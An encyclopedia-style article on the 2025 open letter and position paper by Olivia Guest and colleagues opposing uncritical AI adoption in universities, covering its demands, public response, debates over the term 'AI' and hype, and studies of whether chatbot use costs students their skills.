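# The paper "Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia" and its open letter

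## The open letter, the paper and the response to them

*Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Olivia Guest, Marcela Suarez and sixteen colleagues, most of them at Dutch universities, first released it in September 2025. It grew out of an open letter that fifteen of the eighteen had helped to launch that June. In both texts the authors ask universities to stop adopting artificial intelligence (AI) products without debate, consent or testing against academic standards. Guest, the first author of both, is a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen who uses the tools of computer science to study how minds work. Iris van Rooij, a professor in the same department, is listed second on the letter and last on the paper.

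The products at issue are mainly chatbots, programs that answer a person's messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The American company OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, in late 2022. Software firms have since built similar tools into products that universities already use, and this is the source of much of the authors' irritation. Andrea Reyes Elizondo, a co-author, gave an online seminar on the paper for Leiden University in February 2026. According to the seminar announcement, software updates arrive "bundled with chatbots", and universities expect staff and students to bring the technology into their teaching and research even though they had no say in this.

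### The letter and its five demands

Guest, van Rooij and colleagues (2025) addressed their letter of 27 June 2025, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, to Dutch universities and universities of applied sciences and their executive boards. The letter names 31 initiators. Fifteen worked at Radboud and the rest at institutions across the country, in fields including microbiology, literature, economics and astronomy. Many hold posts in AI or computer science, so the protest came partly from within the field.

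They make five demands:

1. Resist AI in the universities' own software, "from Microsoft to OpenAI to Apple". The initiators object that universities give away data on which companies then train their models.
2. Ban AI for student assignments, as universities already ban essay mills (businesses that sell ready-made essays), so that students have the time and space to do the work themselves.
3. Stop normalising AI hype. The initiators write that the technologies "do not have the advertised capacities" and that adopting them puts students and academics at risk of breaking ethical, legal and scientific standards.
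4. Strengthen academic freedom, the freedom of scholars to decide how they teach and research without improper pressure. Staff should be able to apply these principles in their classrooms, in their research and on the computer systems that their work obliges them to use.
5. Sustain critical thinking about AI, keep scholarly discussion free from the conflicts of interest that industry funding causes, and always leave "reasoned resistance" open as an option.

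The opening paragraph contains a sixth request, separate from the list, that universities reconsider any direct financial relationship with AI companies. The initiators compare those companies to the tobacco and petroleum industries.

The letter's demands are stronger than its title. The title refers to *uncritical* adoption, which leaves room for adoption after careful thought. The first two demands, to resist AI in university software and ban it in student assignments, leave very little room because they apply regardless of how carefully anyone has considered its use. Much of the later argument over the letter, among both signatories and non-signatories, stems from this difference.

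The letter also offers little evidence for its claims, as open letters tend to. Its initiators state flatly that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning and deskill critical thought". They append a reading list of 45 works but do not link particular claims to particular works. The third demand has the further weakness that its statement about what the technologies cannot do was about the products of mid-2025, so it goes out of date faster than any other part of the letter.

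Four of the initiators, Guest, van Rooij, Suarez and Barbara Müller, already used the term "critical AI literacy" for what they wanted to teach, which is the knowledge people need to tell sound claims about AI from hype and to refuse AI products on informed grounds. The letter's reading list includes an article by the four on the subject. Later in 2025 they described their position in *No AI Gods, No AI Masters*, an essay for the website Civics of Technology. Guest quotes it at length on the *Critical AI* page of olivia.science, a personal site. They write that their AI students and colleagues are "often already ensnared by uncritical computationalist ideology", roughly the unexamined belief that thinking is a kind of computing. They add, "We have the expertise to fix that, but not always the institutional support." That complaint partly explains why AI lecturers appealed to the people who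 run universities.

### From letter to paper

The paper appeared on the research repository Zenodo on 5 September 2025 as a preprint, a version made public before journal publication. The next day, the initiators linked to it on the letter's page. The paper expands the letter's claims, which took up about a page, into a detailed argument with references for each point.

Three of the paper's eighteen authors, Natalia Scharfenberg, Jed Brown and Dagmar Monett, were not among the letter's named initiators. Scharfenberg, a Radboud lecturer, had signed the letter. Monett, a computer scientist in Berlin, is known for work on definitions of intelligence and for criticism of AI hype, and is listed thirteenth in both the preprint and the journal version. The letter's reading list already included two of Monett's works, a 2025 article with Paquet against the commodification of education and a 2024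 conference paper with Grigorescu on what they call the AI myth. The author list does not show who drafted which passage, and there is no good reason to credit any particular argument to Monett.

Radboud University's communications staff publicised the preprint that month in a news item, *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*. In it, van Rooij complains that AI often enters classrooms and research "without proper debate or consent". Guest adds that universities have lent respectability to harmful products before. The item presents the authors' case sympathetically and includes no reply from anyone responsible for the university's AI policy.

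The journal *Digital Culture & Education* posted the final version on 8 May 2026, in volume 16, issue 2, pages 85–118. The authors had rewritten the abstract. In the 2025 version, which the blog beSpacific reposted under the paper's title, they begin by saying that society took up tobacco, combustion engines and social media uncritically, or had them imposed on it. They call these "collective blunders" and regret their own "involvement or apathy as scientists". They then recall the June letter, which appealed to their employers to rethink.

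Guest and colleagues begin the 2026 abstract by arguing that AI companies and their rhetoric "infringe on academia in harmful ways". They still mention tobacco, but they replace combustion engines with petroleum and drop social media and the open letter. They also add two arguments that the earlier abstract had not spelled out. The first is that phrases such as "generative AI" hinder scholarly discussion by design. The second is that readers should reject certain frames, ready-made ways of describing an issue that settle in advance which answers seem reasonable. Examples are the frame that everyone must embrace the future and the one in which students are all cheating or all need AI. In both abstracts, they call on universities to counter the industry's marketing, hype and harm and to safeguard expertise, academic freedom and scientific integrity, among other things. The earlier abstract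 reads as a grievance against employers, while the 2026 one reads as an argument about language, which is probably more relevant outside the Netherlands.

### Signatures, press and sister letters

The letter had more than 1,100 signatures by early September 2025. By mid-November 2026 it had 2,078, of which the petition site marked 1,919 as verified. More than half of the total came in the first ten weeks or so. Many signatories are lecturers, professors or doctoral candidates, but the list also includes a lawyer, a privacy officer, a project manager and a secondary-school teacher of Dutch. Some signatories live abroad. The letter found a sizeable public, but the signatures don't show what share of Dutch university staff agree with it.

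The Dutch daily *Trouw* covered the letter within two weeks, with a headline, in translation, about teachers calling for a stop to AI in the classroom and whether that was still possible. The technology journalist Brian Merchant gave the paper its first prominent coverage in the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, under a headline that described it as a "forceful call". By 9 September 2025, Business of Tech, a news outlet for IT service providers, was sharing Merchant's piece with its audience. Guest's *Critical AI* page also lists articles in *Nature*, *The New York Times* and *Rolling Stone*. Going by their headlines, those articles deal with AI in universities or with invented citations more broadly, so they are weak evidence of attention to the letter itself.

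Guest and the others used the letter's page to publicize related campaigns. On 24 November 2025 they announced a German version and asked colleagues in Germany to sign it. In December they pointed readers to another open letter, on how universities should shape their digital future.

The most visible of these campaigns had a different target, the European Commission. On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists wrote to its president, Ursula von der Leyen, asking her to withdraw her statement in May that AI was expected to approach human reasoning "next year", according to *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, by the regulatory news service MLex. They argued that the claim rested on technology executives' marketing and lacked scientific evidence. In effect, they were making the Dutch letter's third demand of a government. A spokesperson answered that the Commission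 was not predicting human-level AI for the following year and meant only that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. This was a much weaker claim than von der Leyen's, but not the retraction the scientists wanted. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who both signed the letter, report in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that it had more than 200 signatures within a week.

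### Silence and a quarrel at Radboud

On 8 July 2025 the initiators emailed the letter to Radboud's executive board, and they asked signatories elsewhere in Dutch higher education to send it to their own employers. On 7 July 2026 Guest posted an update on the letter's page, writing that the board had not replied and that this seemed "a very long time for even a short reply". The page has no information on whether any other Dutch board replied.

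Meanwhile, the dispute had spread to Radboud in'to Languages, the university's language centre, which did respond. The centre has to fund itself by selling courses, and it was advertising a workshop called "Writing Smarter with Generative AI". Guest attacked the course on social media, and someone asked about it at the university's General Assembly. The campus magazine Vox then presented both sides in *Scientists critical of Radboud's 'in'to Languages' AI courses*, when the letter had passed 1,800 signatures.

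Van Rooij objected that the advertisement presented writing with AI as acceptable and efficient, even though people who take the course risk committing plagiarism. Van Rooij also cited the Dutch code of conduct for research integrity, which makes honesty a core value, and called the mention of ChatGPT in the advertisement an example of "techno-fascist ideology". Guest said the text showed that the centre's staff were not AI experts, even though the university had a whole department of them.

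Sylvia van der Weerden, the centre's director, replied that the courses are intended for staff and outside professionals, not students. She said that the workshops cover reliability, bias, privacy, sustainability and dependence on technology, and that tutors tell Radboud staff they may use only one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot Chat. She agreed that her tutors are not AI researchers and said they do not claim to be. She also regretted that colleagues had come under attack on social media. Van Rooij answered that the criticism was directed at an organisation and was covered by academic freedom.

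The critics, as *Vox* quotes them, argue from the advertisement, and the director describes her own product, so neither account settles what happens in the workshops. The two sides also use the word "critical" differently. Van der Weerden says that her centre endorses critical AI literacy, by which she means constantly weighing opportunities against risks. Van Rooij, who leads the university's project of that name, told *Vox* that one of its goals is to help students and academics find ways of *resisting* AI in their daily work. A well-taught chatbot course is therefore an example of critical AI literacy in the director's sense, but close to a contradiction in terms in van Rooij's.

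### Signing with reservations, and refusing

Egon Willighagen, a researcher at Maastricht University, kept the letter open for weeks before endorsing it. In the blog post *AI Technologies in Academia* (18 August 2025), Willighagen described wanting to sign but getting stuck on the first paragraphs several times. Those paragraphs do not define AI, and further down the initiators give examples, such as chatbots and large language models, instead of a definition. The first paragraphs also invoke the "spirit" of the European Union's AI Act, a 144-page law that Willighagen had not read.

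Willighagen read the Act, found that it exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and concluded that the law does not apply to academia and that the initiators could therefore appeal only to its spirit. This conclusion is too broad, because the exemption, as Willighagen quotes it, covers systems built solely for research, and a general-purpose chatbot used in a classroom is not such a system.

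Willighagen disagreed with the second demand, a ban on AI, as it was worded. Willighagen argued that an essay no longer tests what a student knows, because LLMs write fluent narratives, and that a ban "may just be distracting from a more fundamental problem", which is how universities assess people. Willighagen still accepted the spirit of the ban, holding that teachers who continue to set written assignments must keep AI out of them, and urged readers to sign the letter too.

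A year later Peter Coles, a cosmologist at Maynooth University in Ireland who blogs as telescoper, also signed. In *On the Uncritical Adoption of "AI" in Academia*, a post of 6 September 2026, Coles copied out all five demands and agreed with every one, adding that "I don't think The Management does though." In the coming term, Coles would count an assignment towards a grade only if it was supervised closely enough to keep AI out. Marks for two mathematical courses would therefore come from in-class tests and a written exam, without phones, laptops or tablets. Students could still check their answers to ungraded practice exercises with ChatGPT or Copilot if they thought it would help. Coles also defended machine learning, without which much research in cosmology would be impossible, and took "uncritical" to be the letter's key word.

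These two supporters read the second demand as a rule about graded work. Neither would use it to ban AI from everything students do, and Willighagen says so openly. Many more of the 2,078 supporters may read it the same way, which is a reason not to treat the total as a count of votes for each of the five demands.

There was little organised opposition. A counter-letter of 12 July 2025, *Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, which defended AI as an aid for disabled students and others, has one recorded signature. Individual critics made more of an impression. In *Against the "Against"*, a post of October 2025, the blog Replication Index objected that the paper "collapses all AI use into 'uncritical adoption'" and so leaves no place for careful use that might speed up learning or sharpen thinking. The writer, who had worked on the reply with ChatGPT, suggested that the paper's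 authors might have benefited from putting their arguments to an AI. The objection has some force against the letter's first two demands, which make no exception for careful users, but less against the other three, which a daily chatbot user could support.

Stephen Downes, a long-standing writer on online learning, thinks AI may be the most heavily criticised technology of recent decades and found some of the authors' arguments weak, such as their use of a 2000 quotation from the philosopher Jerry Fodor against neural networks. Downes's main objection was to the paper's focus on AI. The authors write that values such as openness, responsibility and diversity should "naturally constrain" its use, and Downes wanted them to defend those values directly, since they do need defending. The letter's fourth and fifth demands, for academic freedom and for discussion without industry money, come fairly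 close to doing that, and a university could grant both without banning anything.

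## How the paper says AI is misnamed and oversold

Guest and colleagues criticize the term "AI" before they defend any academic value. They write that it has "no fixed meaning" today, since people use it for anything from a field of study to a piece of software. A university has to know what kind of thing a product is before judging it, and can't learn that from the label.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a similar complaint. She lists some of what "AI" covers: programs that play chess or Go, machine translation, automatic transcription, recommendation systems, photo matching, generators of text and images, and software that supposedly predicts from a photo of a face whether someone is a criminal. Bender calls this lumping together "part of the marketing pitch", because it suggests a single technology. A buyer who has heard of AI's success at Go may then think better of the software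 that supposedly identifies criminals.

The meaning of "AI" also changes over time. A history column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quotes the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge on internet chatbots that ran on canned scripts: "Chatbots of this kind are not AI." Today, people at the columnist's university who mention artificial intelligence almost certainly mean a chatbot or something similar.

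### Four overlapping sets

Guest and colleagues offer a glossary and a diagram to clarify the terms. The diagram shows AI as a set containing four overlapping sets: LLMs, chatbots, neural networks, and generative models. Any program that converses counts as a chatbot, regardless of the technology behind it. Neural networks are programs made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. Generative models are statistical models of how data are distributed.

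"Generative" is the term that causes the most trouble. To sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, a discriminative model learns only *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of label *y* given email *x*. A generative model learns *p*(*x*, *y*), how emails and labels occur together, so it also captures what typical spam looks like and can in principle produce more of it. Linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s for sorting cases into groups, is generative in this sense despite its name, but few people who announce a university strategy on "generative AI" have it in mind.

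ELIZA, AlexNet and ChatGPT show how the sets differ. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, held conversations by matching keywords to scripted replies. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, labels photographs.

| System | Chatbot | Neural network | Generative model | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | yes | no | no | no |
| AlexNet | no | yes | no | no |
| ChatGPT | yes | probably | probably | probably |

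ChatGPT's row is marked "probably" because OpenAI keeps the code closed, and Guest and colleagues point out that outsiders can only make an educated guess. The guess is fairly safe for the core of the product, because GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", as Boston College Libraries' *Generative AI* glossary explains, and a transformer is a type of neural network. But ChatGPT is an interface that houses several models of different types, as the personal blog vale.rocks notes, so it has no obvious place in a diagram of models. OpenAI can also change those parts at any time.

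### What goes wrong in a policy

Suppose a faculty bans students from using AI in assessed work. One student asks a chatbot for an essay. Another dictates an essay because of a disability, and a neural network transcribes the speech. A third runs linear discriminant analysis in a statistics package. Read literally, the rule bans all three. In practice the examiners will pursue only the first, so what the rule bans depends on what they have in mind. Changing the wording to "generative AI" would probably allow the dictation, but it would still ban the third student's analysis, because linear discriminant analysis is a generative model in the technical sense.

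Lawmakers have run into the same problem. The European Commission's White Paper on AI described it as technologies "that combine data, algorithms and computing power". According to the website AI Myths, the Dutch group ALLAI objected that this covers every piece of software ever written. In the University of Antwerp's *Silence after the storm*, the researcher Weyn compares the AI debate to one about "transport" in which one person worries about road deaths, another wants cycle lanes and a third argues for road pricing. Weyn would divide AI by function, for example by separating systems that only answer questions from those that also act, such as by booking a trip. A faculty could also base its rules on function and forbid students to hand in sentences that a program composed for them.

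The letter criticizes companies for exploiting the "conceptual unclarity" of the term "AI", but its own ban on AI in student assignments does not specify which kinds it covers. The paper's glossary partly fixes this.

A vague word can still be useful. *AI: Meaning, Scope, and Outlook* (Segessenmann and Stadelmann, 2026) also finds that current definitions lack cohesion, but traces the differences more to philosophical starting points than to disputes about evidence. It proposes a cautious working definition, roughly the simulation of behaviour that people usually associate with human intelligence. Guest's own proposal is also broad. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) treats AI as a relationship in which artefacts appear to do human cognitive labour, a description that seems to cover pocket calculators.

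The paper is less convincing when it claims that phrases such as "generative AI" dazzle people "by design". Statisticians were using "generative" long before companies sold chatbots. People with nothing to sell also use "AI" loosely. Aalto Scientific Computing's *What is AI?*, written by research engineers at Aalto University in Finland, reports that their colleagues' "AI" questions have turned out to be about web interfaces, programming libraries, and laws and regulations. Companies benefit from the confusion, but that isn't evidence that they planned it.

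### "We must embrace the future"

The authors then move from single words to frames. Monett had already worked on this subject with Grigorescu in their 2024 conference paper, *Deconstructing the AI Myth: Fallacies and Harms of Algorithmification*. Guest and colleagues likewise treat the frames as harmful errors in reasoning.

One claim the paper rejects is that AI is coming whatever anyone does, so universities must adapt or fall behind. It replies that inevitability is "just a marketing frame", in the words of Radboud University's news item. This framing helps sellers because customers who accept it stop asking whether to buy. The paper ends by comparing AI to smoking, which people gave up individually while also demanding regulation of the industry. It calls for both responses to AI, and says that "We and our students can choose not to use these technologies." Virginia Dignum, a professor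 of responsible AI at Umeå University, also rejects inevitability. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Dignum argues that technology reflects human decisions about what to build and who benefits.

The newsletter Cognitive Bleed disputes the smoking comparison. A teacher can keep cigarettes out of a classroom, but AI is already inside Word, Google and web search. The writer, who teaches academic writing, also doubts that people choose freely when the easy option is this good. In one workshop, the class spent over 90 minutes on principles for writing clear sentences, then saw examples of LLMs breaking them. Three of the four teams were still happy to let AI do all the revising.

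This objection holds against the advice to quit individually, since no lecturer can remove the chatbot from Word for everyone. It is weaker against the claim that adoption is not inevitable, because software companies chose to put chatbots into their products, and universities are large customers that can bargain over what they buy.

The frame appeared again on 17 November 2026, when the Guild, a network of European research-intensive universities, announced an insight paper. *AI challenges universities at their core* (2026) warns that Europe's universities will be "left behind globally" and their existence will be under threat unless universities confront what AI is doing to knowledge. This sounds like the rhetoric that Guest and colleagues reject, and the announcement gives no example of a university that has fallen behind.

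The Guild's recommendations are less one-sided. It wants universities to hold debates that lead to concrete outcomes, and it admits that it does not yet have answers to many of the questions. It says AI should improve the quality of teaching, not the quantity. It also wants the EU to pay for European AI infrastructure so that universities depend less on commercial providers. The letter's initiators share the worry about dependence, but they disagree with the Guild about refusing AI. The Guild says that how to use AI critically "must become part of learning outcomes in every subject", which leaves little room for a philosophy or drawing course that decides not to use it. This is a milder form of the inevitability frame, because the Guild treats the spread of AI as settled and leaves open only what universities should do about it.

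Universities have options besides refusing AI or racing to adopt it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that universities cannot compete with private laboratories at the technological frontier and proposes that they evaluate and curate knowledge instead. The education researcher Neil Selwyn objects to AI in schools on many grounds, including surveillance and exploited labour. But in *Thinking Differently – Rather Than Dismissively – About AI and Education*, he would not rule out AI designed to improve education without those harms, and he asks whether anyone can build it.

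### "This time is different"

The second frame is that earlier waves of excitement about AI ended in disappointment but this one is different. Guest and colleagues respond with quotations. The blog post *70 years of AI hype* (2025) reproduces several of them because they "read as if they could have been written yesterday".

The oldest example comes from the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in which John McCarthy and colleagues introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence". They wanted "a 2 month, 10 man study" of how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected to make significant progress on at least one of these that summer.

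Two others date from the 1980s. In 1984 the sociologist Sherry Turkle called AI a "colonizing discipline". She argued that its members could not master every field they wanted to take over, so they needed to believe that the traditional wisdom of those fields did not deserve serious attention, an attitude she called "intellectual hubris". A year later Tom Athanasiou wrote that the culture of AI encouraged "a firm, even snide, conviction that it's just a matter of time" and that the field would not examine its own failures.

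The quotations are good evidence of how people in the field behave. Turkle's could describe a technology executive explaining education to teachers. But the quotations are much weaker evidence of what the machines can do. Programs now use language fluently, solve problems that only mathematicians could solve before, and write much of the code for their successors. McCarthy's group was decades off in its prediction about the summer, but most of its list has come true. Athanasiou mocked the belief that it was just a matter of time, but that belief was right about a good part of the list.

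*Emphasizing Deliberation and Critical Thinking in an AI Hype World* (2025) describes the field's past as a "repeating cycle of bubbles and crashes", which is accurate enough. Past crashes are a good reason to be careful with a long contract, but they don't show that the present systems will fail. Investors can lose a fortune on a technology that works, as many did on railways.

### Likeness to people, and the circularity charge

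The third frame is that AI systems think, understand, learn and want to help, as people do. Guest and colleagues call this anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that lack them. When a chatbot writes "I" and apologises, readers imagine a person behind the words.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the habit of treating AI systems as human to causes including their natural language, their emotional tone, the tasks they do that people normally do, and the words we use for them. It also explains that the habit is riskier with AI systems than with a teddy bear because people act on the systems' suggestions and weigh their advice much as they would a colleague's.

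Researchers also commonly describe LLMs in human-like terms, and increasingly so, according to *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), which analyzed hundreds of thousands of articles. It identifies five assumptions behind these terms, including that a model must reason in natural language and that researchers should test it on benchmarks made for humans. But it also acknowledges that such assumptions are often useful, which is the best reply to *Against the Uncritical Adoption*. For example, "The model misunderstood the question" is quick to say and often helps people predict what will happen next. Banning such phrases would remove a useful shorthand without showing what the model can do.

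The circularity charge goes further. In *No AI Gods, No AI Masters*, which olivia.science quotes, Guest and three co-authors write that the idea of human-like systems as a sensible or possible goal "is the result of circular reasoning and anthropomorphism". Spelled out, the reasoning they object to runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers assume that a human capacity, say reasoning, amounts to giving the right answers on a certain kind of test.
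2. Engineers build a system that gives the right answers.
3. The researchers conclude that the system reasons as people do.

The third step follows only if the first is true, and the test didn't establish that. We can learn something from a person's good score on a reasoning test because we already know a lot about people. A program could get the same score in a completely different way.

The problem goes back to the start of the field. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, takes human intelligence as its model, and that McCarthy's goal for Dartmouth was also explicitly human-centred. But a machine can pass the test without being like a human.

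The circularity charge is sound for tests that assume a likeness to people, but many tests don't. People can check whether a bridge design holds its load or whether a proof is valid without a theory of the human mind. When a system passes tests of this kind, the charge still counts against calling it human-like, but doesn't show that it is incapable.

### The capability claim and the results of 2026

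The letter's third demand is based on the claim that AI products can't do what they are advertised to do. Radboud's news item went further, quoting the researchers as saying that AI "is not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work". Three results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with this.

The first concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He conjectured that the count grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

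The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Confirming such a counterexample only requires computing the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been unlikely to find it.

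The third result is in computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps, and many researchers assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. They used this assumption to argue that other problems must also be slow to solve. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026) by lowering the exponent to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two then simplified and strengthened. The speed-up is too small to matter in practice.

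These results are academic work by any ordinary standard. They show that AI can produce real research, which refutes the claim in its general form. The letter's statement that a model's output is "at best" accidentally true is also wrong here, because people can check a proof and these proofs are correct.

A narrower claim still holds, which is that it is fair to ask a seller whether a given product does what the seller promises for a given task. OpenAI and Anthropic obtained the Erdős and 3SUM results with internal models, not the chatbots that come with a university's office software. Mathematics is also unusual in how firmly answers can be checked. A literature review has no such check, and a tired reader can miss invented references in a fluent one.

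Much of the paper doesn't depend on its claim about AI's capabilities. The term "AI" can be too vague for a policy however good the products are. The objections to company money, closed code and bringing in AI without asking staff or students don't depend on the claim either. A university doesn't have to buy a system because it can prove theorems. Better AI may even strengthen the argument about lost skills, since students have more reason to hand over their work to a program that does it well. But it weakens the letter's remark that the models are "useless to us" and any hope that universities can wait for the technology to fail.

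In *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, Trotta (2026), a physicist at SISSA in Trieste and Imperial College London, accepts that AI is powerful and offers much promise, but argues for restraint in using it for research. Trotta recalls a colleague's delight at finishing in a day, with an LLM writing the code, work that used to take three months. But Trotta argues that academia exists to advance knowledge *for humans*, and that faster results alone do not meet this aim.

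## Whether AI use costs students their skills

Nobody needs another student essay on why the French Revolution turned violent. A lecturer sets it so that students learn to read sources, build an argument and write clearly, and an excellent essay from a chatbot teaches them none of this. The authors' argument about lost skills goes:

1. Students acquire academic skills by doing the work.
2. Chatbots can do that work for them.
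3. Students who hand the work over don't acquire the skill, and without it they can't notice or repair the machine's errors.
4. Universities should therefore keep chatbots out of assignments.

In *Bullshit universities*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) oppose AI teaching but grant that ChatGPT writes essays as good as those of most undergraduates. They also argue that students learn what is true in a subject partly by learning how to do things in it. Guest described the consequence in Radboud University's news item, saying that students who learn through automation "won't be able to solve problems when something actually breaks".

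To justify a ban, one must also assume that students would obey it and do the work themselves, and that every use of a chatbot replaces practice they need. Most of the dispute is about these two assumptions.

### One essay, three students

Suppose three students get the essay on the Revolution. Anna reads the sources, works out an argument and writes it up, then has a chatbot format the footnotes. Bram, who has never written a long essay, has the chatbot write it and changes a few words. Chris wrote good essays without help two years ago but has let a chatbot draft everything since, and now struggles to start a page alone.

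Anna is engaging in cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to something outside the head, such as notes, a calculator or a chatbot. This is harmless here because the course isn't meant to teach footnote formats, but it might be harmful in a course on editing historical documents. "Deskilling" covers both Bram, who never acquires a skill, and Chris, who loses one. Chris at least remembers being able to write and can start practising again, whereas Bram has no earlier ability to compare with the present.

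Medical researchers have studied both problems. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites work on Bram's problem, "never-skilling", in medical education. *Brainrot* (2026) cites an observational study at several centres on Chris's problem, examining whether endoscopists lose skill after working with AI. Universities mostly teach people in Bram's position, so the letter most needs evidence about beginners.

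### Ironies of automation

The worry about unnoticed errors is much older than chatbots. The letter's reading list includes *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people who run automated industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that automation makes this job harder. Operators who seldom run the process by hand get worse at it, yet they have to step in when conditions are unusual and skill matters most. People are also bad at watching a machine that nearly always works.

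The first operators of an automated plant could cope because they had learned on the manual one, but their successors would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, in which people rarely intervene, may need the most spending on training.

Today's lecturers resemble that first generation. Van Laarhoven and van Vugt (2025), in *GenAI aan rechtenfaculteiten* ("Generative AI in law faculties"), observe that colleagues who pride themselves on recognizing nonsense in generated text can do so because they did the work themselves for years. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from online discussions: thinking critically about AI output takes skills that uncritical use may keep students from developing. Sparrow and Flenady add that people tend to over-trust a computer that is usually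 right, which is called automation bias, and that checking its output is often more demanding than doing the task.

Guest expected things to break "often, based on the AI output we now see". Bainbridge's argument doesn't depend on frequent errors, since rare ones are harder to catch. But the comparison between students and plant operators has limits, because an operator may have only minutes to act, while a student can spend an afternoon checking references. And if a tool becomes so reliable that nobody has to step in, as with pocket calculators, the need to fix its errors is no longer a reason to keep the skill. "Against the Uncritical Adoption" would then have to argue that the skill is worth having for its own sake, or that people need it to learn something else.

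### The survey on the letter's reading list

The initiators state as fact that AI use hinders learning. For one directly relevant study on their list, *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media, and interviewed 50 of them. The survey's 23 questions covered their use of AI tools, their habit of offloading tasks to digital devices and their critical thinking. People who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, and Gerlich's analysis attributed part of this link to offloading.

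The strength of the link is unclear because the article reports the same correlation as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. Squaring these values shows that the two measures share either about a quarter or nearly half of their variation. In a *Correction* (2025) to a different table, which had duplicated the one before it, Gerlich stated that the conclusions were unaffected.

Even with tidier figures, Gerlich's study couldn't establish cause, because it measured everything at one time. Heavy AI use may weaken critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking things through may also use AI more often. Respondents aged 17 to 25 used AI more and scored lower, but they also differ from older people in many other ways. Gerlich's regression adjusts for demographic differences, but not for factors the study didn't measure. Much of the data is also self-reported.

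Only 28% of Gerlich's respondents were students and almost half held doctorates, which makes the sample an odd one for a letter about students. Gerlich also counts virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as "AI tools", a loose use of "AI" that the letter's initiators complain about elsewhere. The survey is a reason to run experiments, but it is a poor basis for saying that something "has been shown".

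### Experiments with and without a chatbot

To find out whether a chatbot causes students to learn less, researchers have to decide at random who gets one. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this at a large high school in Turkey for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which was published in a journal in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Their four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

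In each session, the students reviewed material that a teacher had already covered and then solved practice problems. One group had only notes and a textbook. Another also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards meant to make it give hints instead of answers. Afterwards, all the students worked without AI.

Students who had practised with GPT Base then scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the students had used it as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, but that does not show that the tutor improved students' skills.

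This is much better evidence for the letter than Gerlich's survey. The study found Bram's problem in a real school, with a comparison group and the kind of product that students use at home. But it covered only four sessions of school mathematics, so it isn't direct evidence about university essays. It also used GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. That probably doesn't help the letter's critics, because a chatbot that gets more answers right is easier for students to rely on instead of doing the work themselves.

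A smaller piece of evidence comes from a randomised trial by Barcaui, which Hendrick describes in *The Death of the University Degree*. Undergraduates studied either with ChatGPT or in the traditional way, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, and the gap remained after an adjustment for study time.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested something different, AI tutors that schools or lecturers had made part of a course. Their results conflict.

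The most favourable result came from Google, which has a commercial interest in the product tested. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, spent about half of their lessons over eight weeks on Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's chatbot Gemini. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how far scores spread around the average) more than those of the other classrooms. Google and Fab AI equate this with moving a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile.

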